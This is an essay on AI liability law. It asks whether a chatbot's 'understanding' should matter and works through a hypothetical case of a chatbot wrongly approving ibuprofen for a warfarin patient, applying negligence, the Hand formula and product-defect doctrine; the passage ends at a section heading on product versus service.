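# Whether liability law should care if an AI system really understands

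## What "understanding" means and what a liability claim must prove

Courts use liability law to decide who must pay for harm. Most of the rules that apply to harmful advice belong to tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, and judges developed them for advice from people such as doctors, pharmacists and brokers. Chatbots now give the same kinds of advice. They run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text, and usually nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does. When an answer hurts someone, a court or legislature has to decide whether liability depends on whether the system understood what it said, or only on what it did and what the people behind it could have foreseen.

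### The warfarin case

In a hypothetical case, a woman on the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot answers that ibuprofen is safe. She takes it for several days and bleeds badly from the stomach.

The answer is wrong for well-known reasons. Warfarin slows clotting, while ibuprofen affects platelets (the cell fragments that start a clot) and can irritate the stomach lining, as Patient.info's *Can I take Warfarin and Ibuprofen together?* explains. Guidance from Britain's National Health Service, *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, lists ibuprofen among the medicines that can affect warfarin and gives paracetamol, at the lowest dose that works, as the safe painkiller. The cohort study *Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti‐inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk* compared 3,177 patients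 on blood thinners alone with 3,177 matched patients who were also prescribed a drug of ibuprofen's type. Major bleeding occurred at 2.77 times the rate in the patients with both prescriptions (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 4.19).

Suppose that two chatbots, System A and System B, give this same answer word for word. System A contains the information that the two drugs together cause bleeding, and would include it in reply to a differently worded question, but leaves it out here. System B doesn't contain that information, and its answer is a guess. The patient and the bleed are also the same in both cases, so if a court treats the two companies differently, the reason has to be a difference inside their systems.

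Real chatbots make mistakes of this kind. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* reports that the chatbot Doubao, when tested on questions about HIV drugs, advised a two-hour gap between rilpivirine and antacids, where clinical guidelines require four hours. The record on warfarin is better. In *ChatGPT and Gemini in warfarin counseling*, Erkan, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had four cardiovascular surgeons rate answers to forty patients' questions. ChatGPT-4o averaged 4.38 out of 5 for scientific adequacy and Gemini averaged 4.17. So the invented case is best read as a rare failure by a chatbot that is usually right, which is also why a patient might reasonably trust it.

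### Conscious, functional and attributed understanding

People who argue about whether a chatbot "really understands" often mean different things by "understands". Conscious understanding is comprehension that its owner experiences, as when a pharmacist sees the word "warfarin" and feels worried. Functional understanding is internal information about a subject that lets a system answer correctly in new cases, whether or not it experiences anything. Attributed understanding is what observers or courts ascribe to a system, either because doing so best explains its behaviour or because a legal rule requires it. By stipulation, System A has functional understanding of the drug interaction and System B lacks it. This leaves open whether either system is conscious.

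The most famous argument against machine understanding is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. He directed it at a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program would answer that the man did not eat it. The story never states this, but the program could infer it from a representation of how restaurants work. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching some symbols with others. He follows the rules so well that people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Critics replied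 that the man in the room is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese.

The Turing test asks whether a machine can pass for human in typed conversation. Searle concluded that passing it proves nothing about understanding, since one system might pass because it understands and another might pass without understanding. His contrast was between a person's grasp of English and the same person's manipulation of Chinese symbols, whereas Systems A and B are both programs, and on his argument neither understands anything. The information about bleeding inside System A resembles the restaurant representation inside Schank's program, which Searle knew about and thought irrelevant. Someone who holds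 that only Searle's kind of understanding should count in law therefore has no ground for treating A and B differently. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out, Searle tied his conclusion to consciousness only in later work. A person who rejects that tie can hold that a program understands without being conscious, which leaves room to treat A and B differently.

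Daniel Dennett started instead from how people predict what a thing will do. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes several strategies. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of physics to the thing's parts. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will work as its maker intended, as people do with alarm clocks. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. People do this when they play against a chess computer and expect it not to take a knight because it "knows" that it would then lose a rook. Dennett claimed that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense, "whatever its innards", as he wrote in his summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988). He was willing to include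 even the thermostat, which Searle also used, as an example of a metaphor that proves nothing.

On Dennett's view, a single exchange about warfarin settles very little. An observer has to see how each chatbot answers other questions about blood thinners, and will credit only System A with the belief if A answers them correctly and System B does not. One of Dennett's rules for ascribing beliefs is that we credit people with the relevant truths their experience has put within their reach, which is why nobody accepts "I didn't know the gun was loaded" from a man who watched the loading. This resembles the legal doctrine of constructive knowledge, under which courts treat a person as knowing what reasonable inquiry would have revealed. Under Dennett's rule, attributed understanding can exceed functional understanding. If System B learned from a library of drug leaflets, an observer would at first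 credit it with knowledge of the danger too, until its other answers showed the gap.

Legal writers who deny that AI systems have minds usually mean the conscious sense, or something close to it. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) write that present systems lack intentions "in the way that humans do", and *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) concludes that generative models have no mental states that amount to intentions. On the other side, Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, mean the attributed sense, and argue that intent in law never described someone's inner life. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who said he had signed away his farm as a joke still had to sell it, because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed an intention to sell. Courts also convict corporations, which have no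 minds, of crimes that require intent. For Gervais and Nay, whether a model's internal representations count as understanding in the philosophers' sense is "beside the point for law".

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", yet Ayres and Balkin want courts to presume, where necessary, that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. The two positions are compatible because one side denies conscious intention while the other defends attributed intention.

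Real disagreement remains over the functional sense because it is the only one that separates A from B by what they contain. Researchers have found internal representations of the outside world in some models, so the idea is not far-fetched. Gervais and Nay also tested behaviour by telling an AI agent, in fifty trials, to build a working web server while files, ports and settings failed around it. The agent sometimes gave up but never replaced the goal with another, and courts commonly infer purpose from that sort of persistence. *Operational Agency* (2026) instead uses goal-directedness as evidence of what the company that built or used the system had in mind, so nobody needs to decide whether the machine has a mind.

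### Whose understanding?

A rule that mentions understanding may refer to the AI system, the developer (the company that trains the model), the professional who uses the system, or the person who receives the advice. Suppose the woman on warfarin asks her pharmacist, who types the question into a chatbot and reads out the reply. The pharmacist is then a deployer, a company or professional that uses an AI system or offers it to others. The pharmacist's understanding of drug interactions bears on whether she should have caught the error. The patient's understanding of chatbots' limits bears on whether any warning was adequate and whether the patient was careless of her own safety. The developer's understanding depends on its test results, its complaints file and the people who read them.

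In many disputes, people confuse what an AI system knows with what its developer knows. "The AI knew" can mean that the model contained the information, or that an engineer had seen the model fail on the same question in testing. These facts may be unrelated. System A could represent the danger for years without anyone at the company finding out. The developer of System B could know that its product lacks information about blood thinners and sell it anyway, in which case System B's developer would be more to blame than System A's, even though System B doesn't understand the danger.

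Defamation law shows how to separate the AI system from the person who uses it. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes sense to ask whether a person who prompts a language model and publishes the result acted with actual malice, but not whether the model did. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise says the defendant who publishes must have the required mental state, whether the mistake began as a human slip or in a carelessly designed machine.

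Some scholars go further and think that talk of machine minds is itself harmful. Soh (2023), in *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions*, draws on psychological research showing that people attribute behaviour too much to the actor's character and too little to circumstances. Soh thinks lawyers repeat this error when they picture an AI system as an autonomous agent and overlook the people who write and rewrite its programming. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, would call harm "AI-mediated" rather than caused by AI. The warning is fair, though Soh's account of human control fits hand-written software better than today's models, whose developers often cannot tell what the models have learned in training.

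### Why the claim must reach a person or a company

Of the four parties, only the AI system cannot be sued. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. Wherever the law has ruled on the matter, AI systems are objects. Someone bitten by a dog claims against its owner, and someone harmed by a chatbot must likewise claim against a person or company. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death suit in Florida, the complaint blamed the chatbot company, and the company's motion to dismiss implied that the user was responsible. For English law, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, also relies on established claims such as negligence and product liability, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address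 AI harms* (2026).

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Technical and legal experts objected that this overestimated the robots' abilities. In 2020, as Soh recounts, the Parliament declared the idea unnecessary because someone nearly always builds, deploys or interferes with the system.

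Personhood would not remove the need for a human. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could find and question. Company law may present a harder case because, according to Gervais and Nay, several American states already allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. A victim could sue that company, but it might have no money and no one to question. Alexander and colleagues think that some future systems may deserve recognition as persons, but accept that classifying present systems as objects is adequate.

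### What each kind of claim requires

Negligence is the basic claim. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. None of these four elements concerns the system's understanding. Courts judge breach objectively, by comparing the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person in the same position and ignoring what the defendant actually thought. To prove causation in the warfarin case, the woman must show that she would not have taken ibuprofen but for the answer, and that the ibuprofen caused the bleed. The cohort study helps her on the second point, though not decisively. If the association is wholly causal, a rate 2.77 times as high implies that about 64% of major bleeds among patients taking both drugs (1 − 1/2.77) would not have happened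 without the second drug, which satisfies the civil test of "more likely than not". At the bottom of the confidence interval, the figure is about 46%, which does not satisfy it.

In a product liability claim, the claimant must prove that the product was defective but need not identify a careless employee. The classic form is strict liability, under which the defendant is liable for harm regardless of how much care it took. The American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of the case law, recognises defects in manufacture, in design, and in instructions or warnings. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks. A claimant suing over a chatbot may first have to show that it is a product, because courts traditionally treated software as information or a service.

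Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong, typically an employer for an employee who injures someone in the course of the job. The employer is liable even if it took care itself. But the claimant must first prove that the employee committed a wrong, and an object with no duties cannot, strictly speaking, commit one. Ayres and Balkin nevertheless think the analogy between an employee and an AI agent is sound, on the principle that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

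Some claims, such as fraud and defamation of a public figure, have a mental-state requirement, meaning that liability depends on intent, knowledge or recklessness. In tort law, a defendant intends harm if they desire it or know that it is substantially certain to follow from their actions. Claims with a mental-state requirement are the most obvious place to argue about Systems A and B, because a claimant might try to present the information inside A as the company's knowledge.

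Professional negligence has the same four elements as ordinary negligence, but the court compares the defendant with a reasonably competent member of the profession. A pharmacist who reads out a chatbot's answer must meet the standard of a reasonably competent pharmacist. Fiduciaries, such as trustees, must put a client's interests first. Ayres and Balkin would require the highest care from them whether a human or an AI system does the work.

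### The order of the questions

A court or legislature that starts with "did it understand?" starts at the wrong end, because for many claims the answer will change nothing. A better order is this:

1. Which person or company is the defendant, and did it train the model, offer it to the public or pass on the answer?
2. Can the claim succeed on conduct alone, because a reasonable defendant would have foreseen and prevented the error, or because the product was defective?
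3. If the claim requires knowledge or intent, who must have it, and can information inside a model count as that person's knowledge or as evidence of it?
4. If no human was at fault, should the company answer for the system as it would for an employee?
5. If a professional stood between the system and the patient, what did professional duty require, and could the professional check the basis of the advice?
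6. If the outcome still depends on the system's inner state, which sense of understanding is relevant, what evidence could prove it, and how will jurors respond to that evidence?
7. Where the rule itself is open to change, which version gives developers better reasons to build safe systems?

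## Judging a negligence claim by conduct and foreseeability

The woman on warfarin would most naturally bring a negligence claim, which is the claim where the chatbot's understanding matters least. She has to show that a company took less care than a reasonable company would have. English judges decided long ago, in a case about a haystack, that honesty and limited intelligence are no defence.

### The standard of the reasonable person

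In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a hayrick on his land near his neighbour's cottages. Over five weeks, people warned him that the hay might catch fire by itself. He said he would "chance it", though he did make a sort of chimney through the rick. The rick ignited and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since he could not help lacking the highest order of intelligence. The court disagreed. Chief Justice Tindal thought such a rule would make liability as variable as the length of each person's foot, so he required the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

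Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave two reasons for judging negligence by conduct in *The Common Law* (1881). Courts cannot measure a person's powers and limitations accurately. More importantly, people who live together need to be able to rely on a certain average of conduct. A man who is born "hasty and awkward" may be forgiven in heaven, Holmes wrote, but his slips trouble his neighbours as much as guilty neglect would.

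The American Law Institute's current Restatement keeps this approach. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. To decide whether the care was reasonable, a court looks mainly at the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of preventing it. So the developer of System B cannot defend itself by pleading that nobody there realised how unreliable the chatbot was about blood thinners if a reasonable developer would have found out. The hayrick owner's plea failed for the same reason.

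### Where actual knowledge counts

A defendant's knowledge still matters in negligence, but mostly when it exceeds what most people know. The Restatement treats above-average skills or knowledge as part of the circumstances, so a defendant who knows more has to use what they know. An adult who understands less than most people gets no corresponding allowance, even if the cause is a mental disability. Suppose one developer's engineers happen to see their chatbot approve ibuprofen for a warfarin patient. The developer must now act on what they saw, even if a reasonable developer would never have run the test. This could tempt companies to avoid testing, but only to a limited extent, because a company that avoids tests a reasonable developer would run is careless for that reason alone.

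Children are the main exception. The Restatement compares a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, and treats children under five as incapable of negligence. A child who does something dangerous that adults normally do, such as driving a car, has to meet the adult standard.

The law makes allowances for a child who is a defendant, but here the defendant is a company, so likening a chatbot to a child does not justify the same allowance. Holmes also thought that courts make allowances for defects that everyone can recognise. People can tell that a six-year-old is a young child and take precautions, but a fluent chatbot gives a patient no sign of a gap in what it knows about blood thinners.

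### Ayres and Balkin's risky agents

Ayres and Balkin extend objective standards to AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. Because present AI systems lack human intentions, a company that hands a task to one might escape rules that depend on intent or knowledge.
2. People and companies are responsible for the system, which acts for them much as an agent acts for a principal and creates risks for others as it does so.
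3. The law already knows how to deal with minds that are hidden or absent. It can ascribe an intention, or it can set a standard of conduct and ignore intention altogether, as negligence does.
4. Where the law does insist on a defendant's actual state of mind, the best reason is to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats understood that they were frightening people, because a stricter rule might deter lawful speech. An AI program has no such freedom to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.
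5. Courts should therefore apply objective standards to AI systems, which in practice means demanding reasonable care from the people who design, train, host and use them. Replacing a human agent with a machine should not lower that duty.

The first and fourth steps are unnecessary for negligence, though they matter for claims that require a particular mental state, such as fraud. The owner of the hayrick had a mind and intentions, and the court ignored them. Even if researchers proved that System A has intentions in the fullest sense, the developer's duty of care would be the same.

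The fifth step could let a company lower its duty of care by replacing people with a machine. Suppose a health insurer replaces a nurse-staffed telephone line with a chatbot, and the chatbot tells a caller that ibuprofen is safe. A nurse who gave that answer would have been negligent, and the insurer would have had to pay. But if the chatbot was carefully designed and thoroughly tested, and the court asks only whether the people behind it took reasonable care, the insurer pays nothing.

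Ayres and Balkin's discussion of defamation points towards that result. They compare a language model with a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a model does not research a topic and check its sources before publication. They would expect designers to choose training material carefully, use filters, test and update the model, and provide warnings, though a warning would not excuse careless design. Even if a designer did all this, the model could still make the mistake.

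*Just Strict Liability* resolves the tension in favour of the victim. On its theory, tort law is about the care that members of a community owe each other. People fail in that care, on this view, when they delegate it to instruments that cannot perceive, contextualise or act as a human would, and they should pay for the harm even if the delegation was reasonable. This is one of the few theories on which a machine's lack of human understanding is itself a ground of liability. However, it does not distinguish System A from System B, since neither perceives a patient as a nurse would.

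### Abbott's reasonable computer

A court can also prevent the insurer's escape by judging what the machine did. Abbott (2018) proposes this in *The Reasonable Computer*, with self-driving cars as his main example. His premise is that suppliers are strictly liable for injuries their machines cause, while people who cause the same injuries are liable only if negligent. In his view, this discourages companies from replacing dangerous human drivers with safer machines. He therefore proposes that if a supplier can show that an autonomous machine is safer than a reasonable person, the court should apply negligence and focus on the machine's act instead of its design. The supplier would still pay the damages.

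Both chatbots fail Abbott's test in the warfarin case, because a reasonable pharmacist would not say that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. The court does not have to examine how either chatbot works. Abbott describes this as treating the computer, in a sense, as a person, but this requires no claim about the computer's mind. The test is also tougher on the developer than ordinary negligence, because proof of careful testing would be no defence. His premise fits a chatbot less well than a car. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that in England, the statute that imposes strict liability for products generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. A company that offers a chatbot there would therefore be worse off under Abbott's test than it is now.

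In a further stage that Abbott proposes, once computers are safer than people and can practically replace them, courts would compare human defendants with a reasonable computer, so a person's best efforts might no longer be enough. Eventually courts would hold computers to the standard of other computers as well. If every chatbot on the market made the same mistake as the one in the warfarin case, the patient's claim could then fail, even though a reasonable pharmacist would have avoided the mistake. Abbott expects computers to keep improving, which would raise the standard, but that would not help a patient injured in the meantime.

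### Selbst's objection about foreseeability

Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) examines tools that make a recommendation to a person who then decides. A court will ask whether that person used the tool with reasonable care. But many of these tools are valuable because they find patterns that people cannot see, so a user often cannot tell an error from a surprising success. No theory of negligence holds people liable for harm that greater care could not have prevented. Selbst therefore expects injured people to lose their cases regularly, even if the tools reduce the total number of injuries. He is reluctant to let product liability take over, because professionals could then shed their own duties by buying "a fancier computer". Ayres and Balkin have a similar worry about substitution. Selbst thinks negligence law may not adapt without legislation that at least requires AI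 to be interpretable and transparent.

The objection is weak where a user can easily check the answer. A pharmacist who reads out the chatbot's reply about ibuprofen could have found the drug interaction in any standard reference. But if a tool recommends a warfarin dose based on several hundred features of a patient's record, and the dose is slightly too high, the pharmacist has nothing obvious to compare it with. Selbst seems right that it would be unfair to call her careless in that case.

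The objection is also about users. A developer can estimate how many answers will be wrong, even though it cannot predict which ones. Selbst writes that errors become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology", and anyone who has the statistics can foresee them. Similarly, a bank can expect some borrowers to default without knowing which ones.

Developers may still argue that they could not have foreseen this particular failure because the path from the system to the injury was too novel, complex or obscure. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects this argument but thinks it puts responsibility in the wrong place. Abungu would have courts use broad categories that favour claimants to decide whether a duty exists, and save the detailed inquiry for breach and for whether the injury was too remote from the carelessness.

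Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how the court describes it. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but held the employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. The equivalent description in the warfarin case is "wrong advice about combining common medicines, followed by an injury of the kind that correct advice prevents". The description "this wording produced this answer" would be too narrow, because hardly anything a language model does would then be foreseeable, and "AI systems make mistakes" would be too broad, because everything would be.

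On the middle description, a developer would struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable, because people already sue over such advice. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Foreseeability is harder to show when a user later commits a crime, as in the duty-to-warn suits against OpenAI. If a system's behaviour is hard to predict, that may itself be a reason for more care. Rane (2026) proposes in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that courts ask whether unpredictable behaviour could cause serious harm in the particular use, and whether a human can override it.

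### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement

The fullest official attempt to apply these principles to AI is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published in its final version on 7 July 2026. It sets out how existing English law applies to harm that nobody caused deliberately, and proposes no reforms. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and the most senior civil judge in England and Wales (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). Abbott was one of the experts the Taskforce consulted.

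The Taskforce's statement does not bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026). Whittaker offers some support for this in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, noting that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. He belonged to the expert group, so he is hardly a neutral judge of its work, but the citations are a matter of record.

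In its January draft, the Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, a technology is autonomous if it can generate outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. The relation between input and output is then unpredictable, the reasoning connecting them is opaque, and the user has limited control over the result. The definition does not mention intelligence or understanding. Systems A and B satisfy it, but Dennett's thermostat does not.

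The Taskforce found "no conceptual reason" why the ordinary law of negligence cannot apply to harm caused by AI failures, and in many cases no practical difficulty either. In the United States, *Law Proofing the Future* argues similarly for relying on general common law instead of new statutes. The Taskforce's view is mostly untested, because few negligence cases about AI failures have reached the courts.

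Whether a company owes a duty of care depends partly on its place in the supply chain. In a Taskforce example cited by A&O Shearman, the developer of a tool that helps radiologists read scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, but *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) says it may owe one when a foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm. Asking about ibuprofen is a foreseeable use of a general chatbot. "Insufficiently tested" presumably refers to testing by whoever chose the use, since otherwise a developer could avoid a duty by not testing.

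The Taskforce expects courts to decide whether a company met the standard of care by looking at industry guidance, expert evidence, how the company chose and tested the model, and whether it should have used AI at all. Nobody wrote the rules that a trained model follows, so a court cannot judge them as it would judge ordinary programming. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce would look instead at the data the system learned from and how the developer tested its outputs. A claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system would fail, so Selbst's problem recurs for the developer.

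The Taskforce largely rejects the defence that the machine's autonomy, rather than the developer, is to blame. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for a system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Mandagere describes the analogy behind this view: when a careless adult gives a child the opportunity to do harm, the child's own choice usually does not relieve the adult of responsibility. The comparison with children therefore counts against AI companies here, although it might have seemed to help them.

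Sometimes nobody can explain why a model produced a particular output. The Taskforce says that a court may then judge the claimant's evidence generously and the developer's critically if the developer should have kept records and did not. It adds that experts can run experiments, for example by asking the model the same question with and without a safeguard and comparing the answers.

### The Hand formula in the warfarin case

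Courts have to decide how much care is reasonable, and the best-known method comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American case about whether a barge's owner should have kept an attendant on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner who omits a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss it would cause, or B < P × L (B here is the burden, not System B). English courts weigh much the same factors, usually without the arithmetic.

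Suppose a chatbot receives 200,000 questions a year about taking other medicines with a blood thinner, and answers 1 in 1,000 wrongly. Suppose also that 5% of the wrong answers lead to a bleed, and each bleed costs $300,000 in treatment, lost earnings and suffering. These figures are invented.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers a year | 200,000 × 1/1,000 | 200 |
| Bleeds a year | 200 × 5% | 10 |
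| Expected harm a year | 10 × $300,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Harm that a drug-interaction check prevents | 90% of $3,000,000 | $2,700,000 |
| Cost of the check | | $400,000 |

The check compares each draft answer with a database of known interactions. It costs $400,000 a year and prevents $2.7 million of harm, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent on Hand's test. This would hold even if the estimates were far off, because the check is worth its cost unless the chatbot's error rate is below about 1 in 6,750. The 90% figure also helps the woman prove causation, since it is evidence that the check would probably have caught the answer that injured her.

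None of these quantities refers to what the system understands. Suppose two chatbots are wrong equally often, but System A's wrong answers all leave out information it contains, while System B's all come from gaps in its information. The expected harm is the same for both, and so is the value of the check.

### Whether System A's internals change what the developer should have foreseen

The developer of System A needed to foresee that the chatbot would leave the warning out, and could learn that only from the chatbot's answers. The developer is therefore not more at fault just because the warning was inside its product all along. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a test of 3,000 realistic questions has about a 95% chance of producing at least one wrong answer, whichever system is tested. After launch, users would get about four wrong answers a week.

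System A's error may even be harder to foresee than System B's. System A's answers depend on how the user words the question, so a developer that tried a few standard wordings might see only correct answers. The same short test could expose System B, which lacks the relevant information however the user asks. The developer of System A, the system with functional understanding, would then have the better excuse. That excuse weakens if reasonable developers test with the varied and untidy questions that patients ask, as they probably should. Looking inside System A might not help its developer foresee the error, because an engineer who found the information about bleeding there could easily be reassured by it.

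The internals can also matter by changing the cost of a precaution. Take a small developer whose chatbot receives 20,000 such questions a year, with the same rates of error and injury. Expected harm is $300,000, and the check would prevent $270,000 of it at a cost of $400,000, so the developer does not have to add the check under Hand's formula. Now suppose that a $20,000 change to the chatbot's instructions, telling it always to mention interactions, would make System A include the warning in most cases but would do little for System B, which has no warning to give. Only System A's developer would be negligent for not making the change. Even here, the court would still ask whether a cheap remedy was available and whether a reasonable developer would have found it, and trying the new instructions on a set of test questions would answer both.

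Careful developers will still injure people. In the original example, one bleed a year still occurs despite the check, and if no further precaution is worth its cost, that patient has no claim in negligence. The patient's best hope would be a claim that does not depend on carelessness. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate when reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, while Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence against the alternatives.

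## Judging whether an AI system is a defective product

A patient injured by a chatbot may have a product liability claim even if the developer was careful. She would have to show that the chatbot is a product and that a defect in it caused her injury.

### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does in an otherwise sound batch. The maker is liable no matter how carefully it inspected the batch. Chatbots rarely have this kind of defect because every user gets the same trained model. If a corrupted file on a server had caused the wrong answer about ibuprofen, the patient could claim for a manufacturing defect, but Systems A and B both ran exactly as their developers released them. She might argue that each answer is a separate item and that the one wrong answer in 1,000 is defective, but courts seldom treat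 a statement as a product, and developers deliberately build some randomness into how a chatbot chooses its words. A court would more likely examine the design.

American courts have two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and the Restatement requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. States differ over which test to use. Florida's Supreme Court chose consumer expectations in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and does not require an alternative design. California allows either test. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant there shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must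 prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

In the warfarin case, the risk-utility test works much like Hand's formula. The patient's proposed alternative design would be the same chatbot with a drug-interaction check added. Since the check costs far less than the harm it prevents, a developer that left it out would probably lose.

The consumer expectations test could also help patients who have no claim in negligence, such as the patient who bleeds each year despite the check, or the patient harmed by the small developer's chatbot, where the check would cost more than the harm it prevents. Neither can point to a better design that is worth its cost, but an ordinary consumer may well expect a chatbot that answers drug questions not to approve a dangerous combination of two common medicines. The developer would reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. It could also cite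 *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which California's Supreme Court confined the test to cases where ordinary users can judge a product's safety from everyday experience. Few people know how language models fail, but a jury might think that the common experience of asking a pharmacist a simple question is enough.

A product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its foreseeable risks. A notice under the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't tell the patient which answers to check. A better warning would appear when a user mentions a blood thinner and tell her to ask a pharmacist before taking anything else. The patient must also prove that the better warning would have made a difference. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that, in Florida, a claimant who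 never read a product's warning cannot blame her injury on its wording. Someone who habitually ignores the notice under the chat window may therefore struggle to win a warning-defect claim.

### What consumers expect from a chatbot that seems to understand

A court can apply all these tests without asking what the product understands. As in negligence, the information inside System A matters only if it makes a precaution less burdensome. The developer need not have known of the defect either. In *Garcia*, the Florida district court noted that a product liability claim does not require such knowledge, but a separate claim that Google had aided and abetted the chatbot company did require actual knowledge.

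Attributed understanding is different because a company can influence what consumers expect. Suppose one company advertises System B as a health assistant that understands your medicines, and another sells the same model as a toy for writing stories. Users of the health assistant will expect sound answers about warfarin, and users of the toy probably won't. A court could therefore find only the health assistant defective, even though both products use the same model.

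Claimants already complain about this kind of presentation. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced suits accusing OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, of making unfounded safety claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also allege that the company falsely called its product "trustworthy and reliable", and that they list dangerous medical advice among the harms. The suits mainly allege deception, but an injured patient could use OpenAI's statements as evidence of what an ordinary consumer expected.

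The closest real parallel to the warfarin case is a suit over the death of Samuel Nelson, a college student, which his family filed in San Francisco on 12 May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT recommended Xanax to relieve nausea from kratom, a herbal supplement with opioid-like effects, without warning him that the combination could kill. ABC15 reports that they also blame the chatbot's personalised manner and say it presented itself as a reliable source of medical guidance. A chatbot's manner can raise users' expectations even if the company's advertising is modest. OpenAI may be able to argue that Nelson was using drugs recreationally, a reply it would not have against a patient with a sore back.

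Under the consumer expectations test, a dangerous chatbot could stop counting as defective without becoming any safer, because people may expect less of chatbots as they hear more about their mistakes. The risk-utility test avoids this problem because the value of a drug-interaction check does not depend on what users believe.

### Product or service: *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

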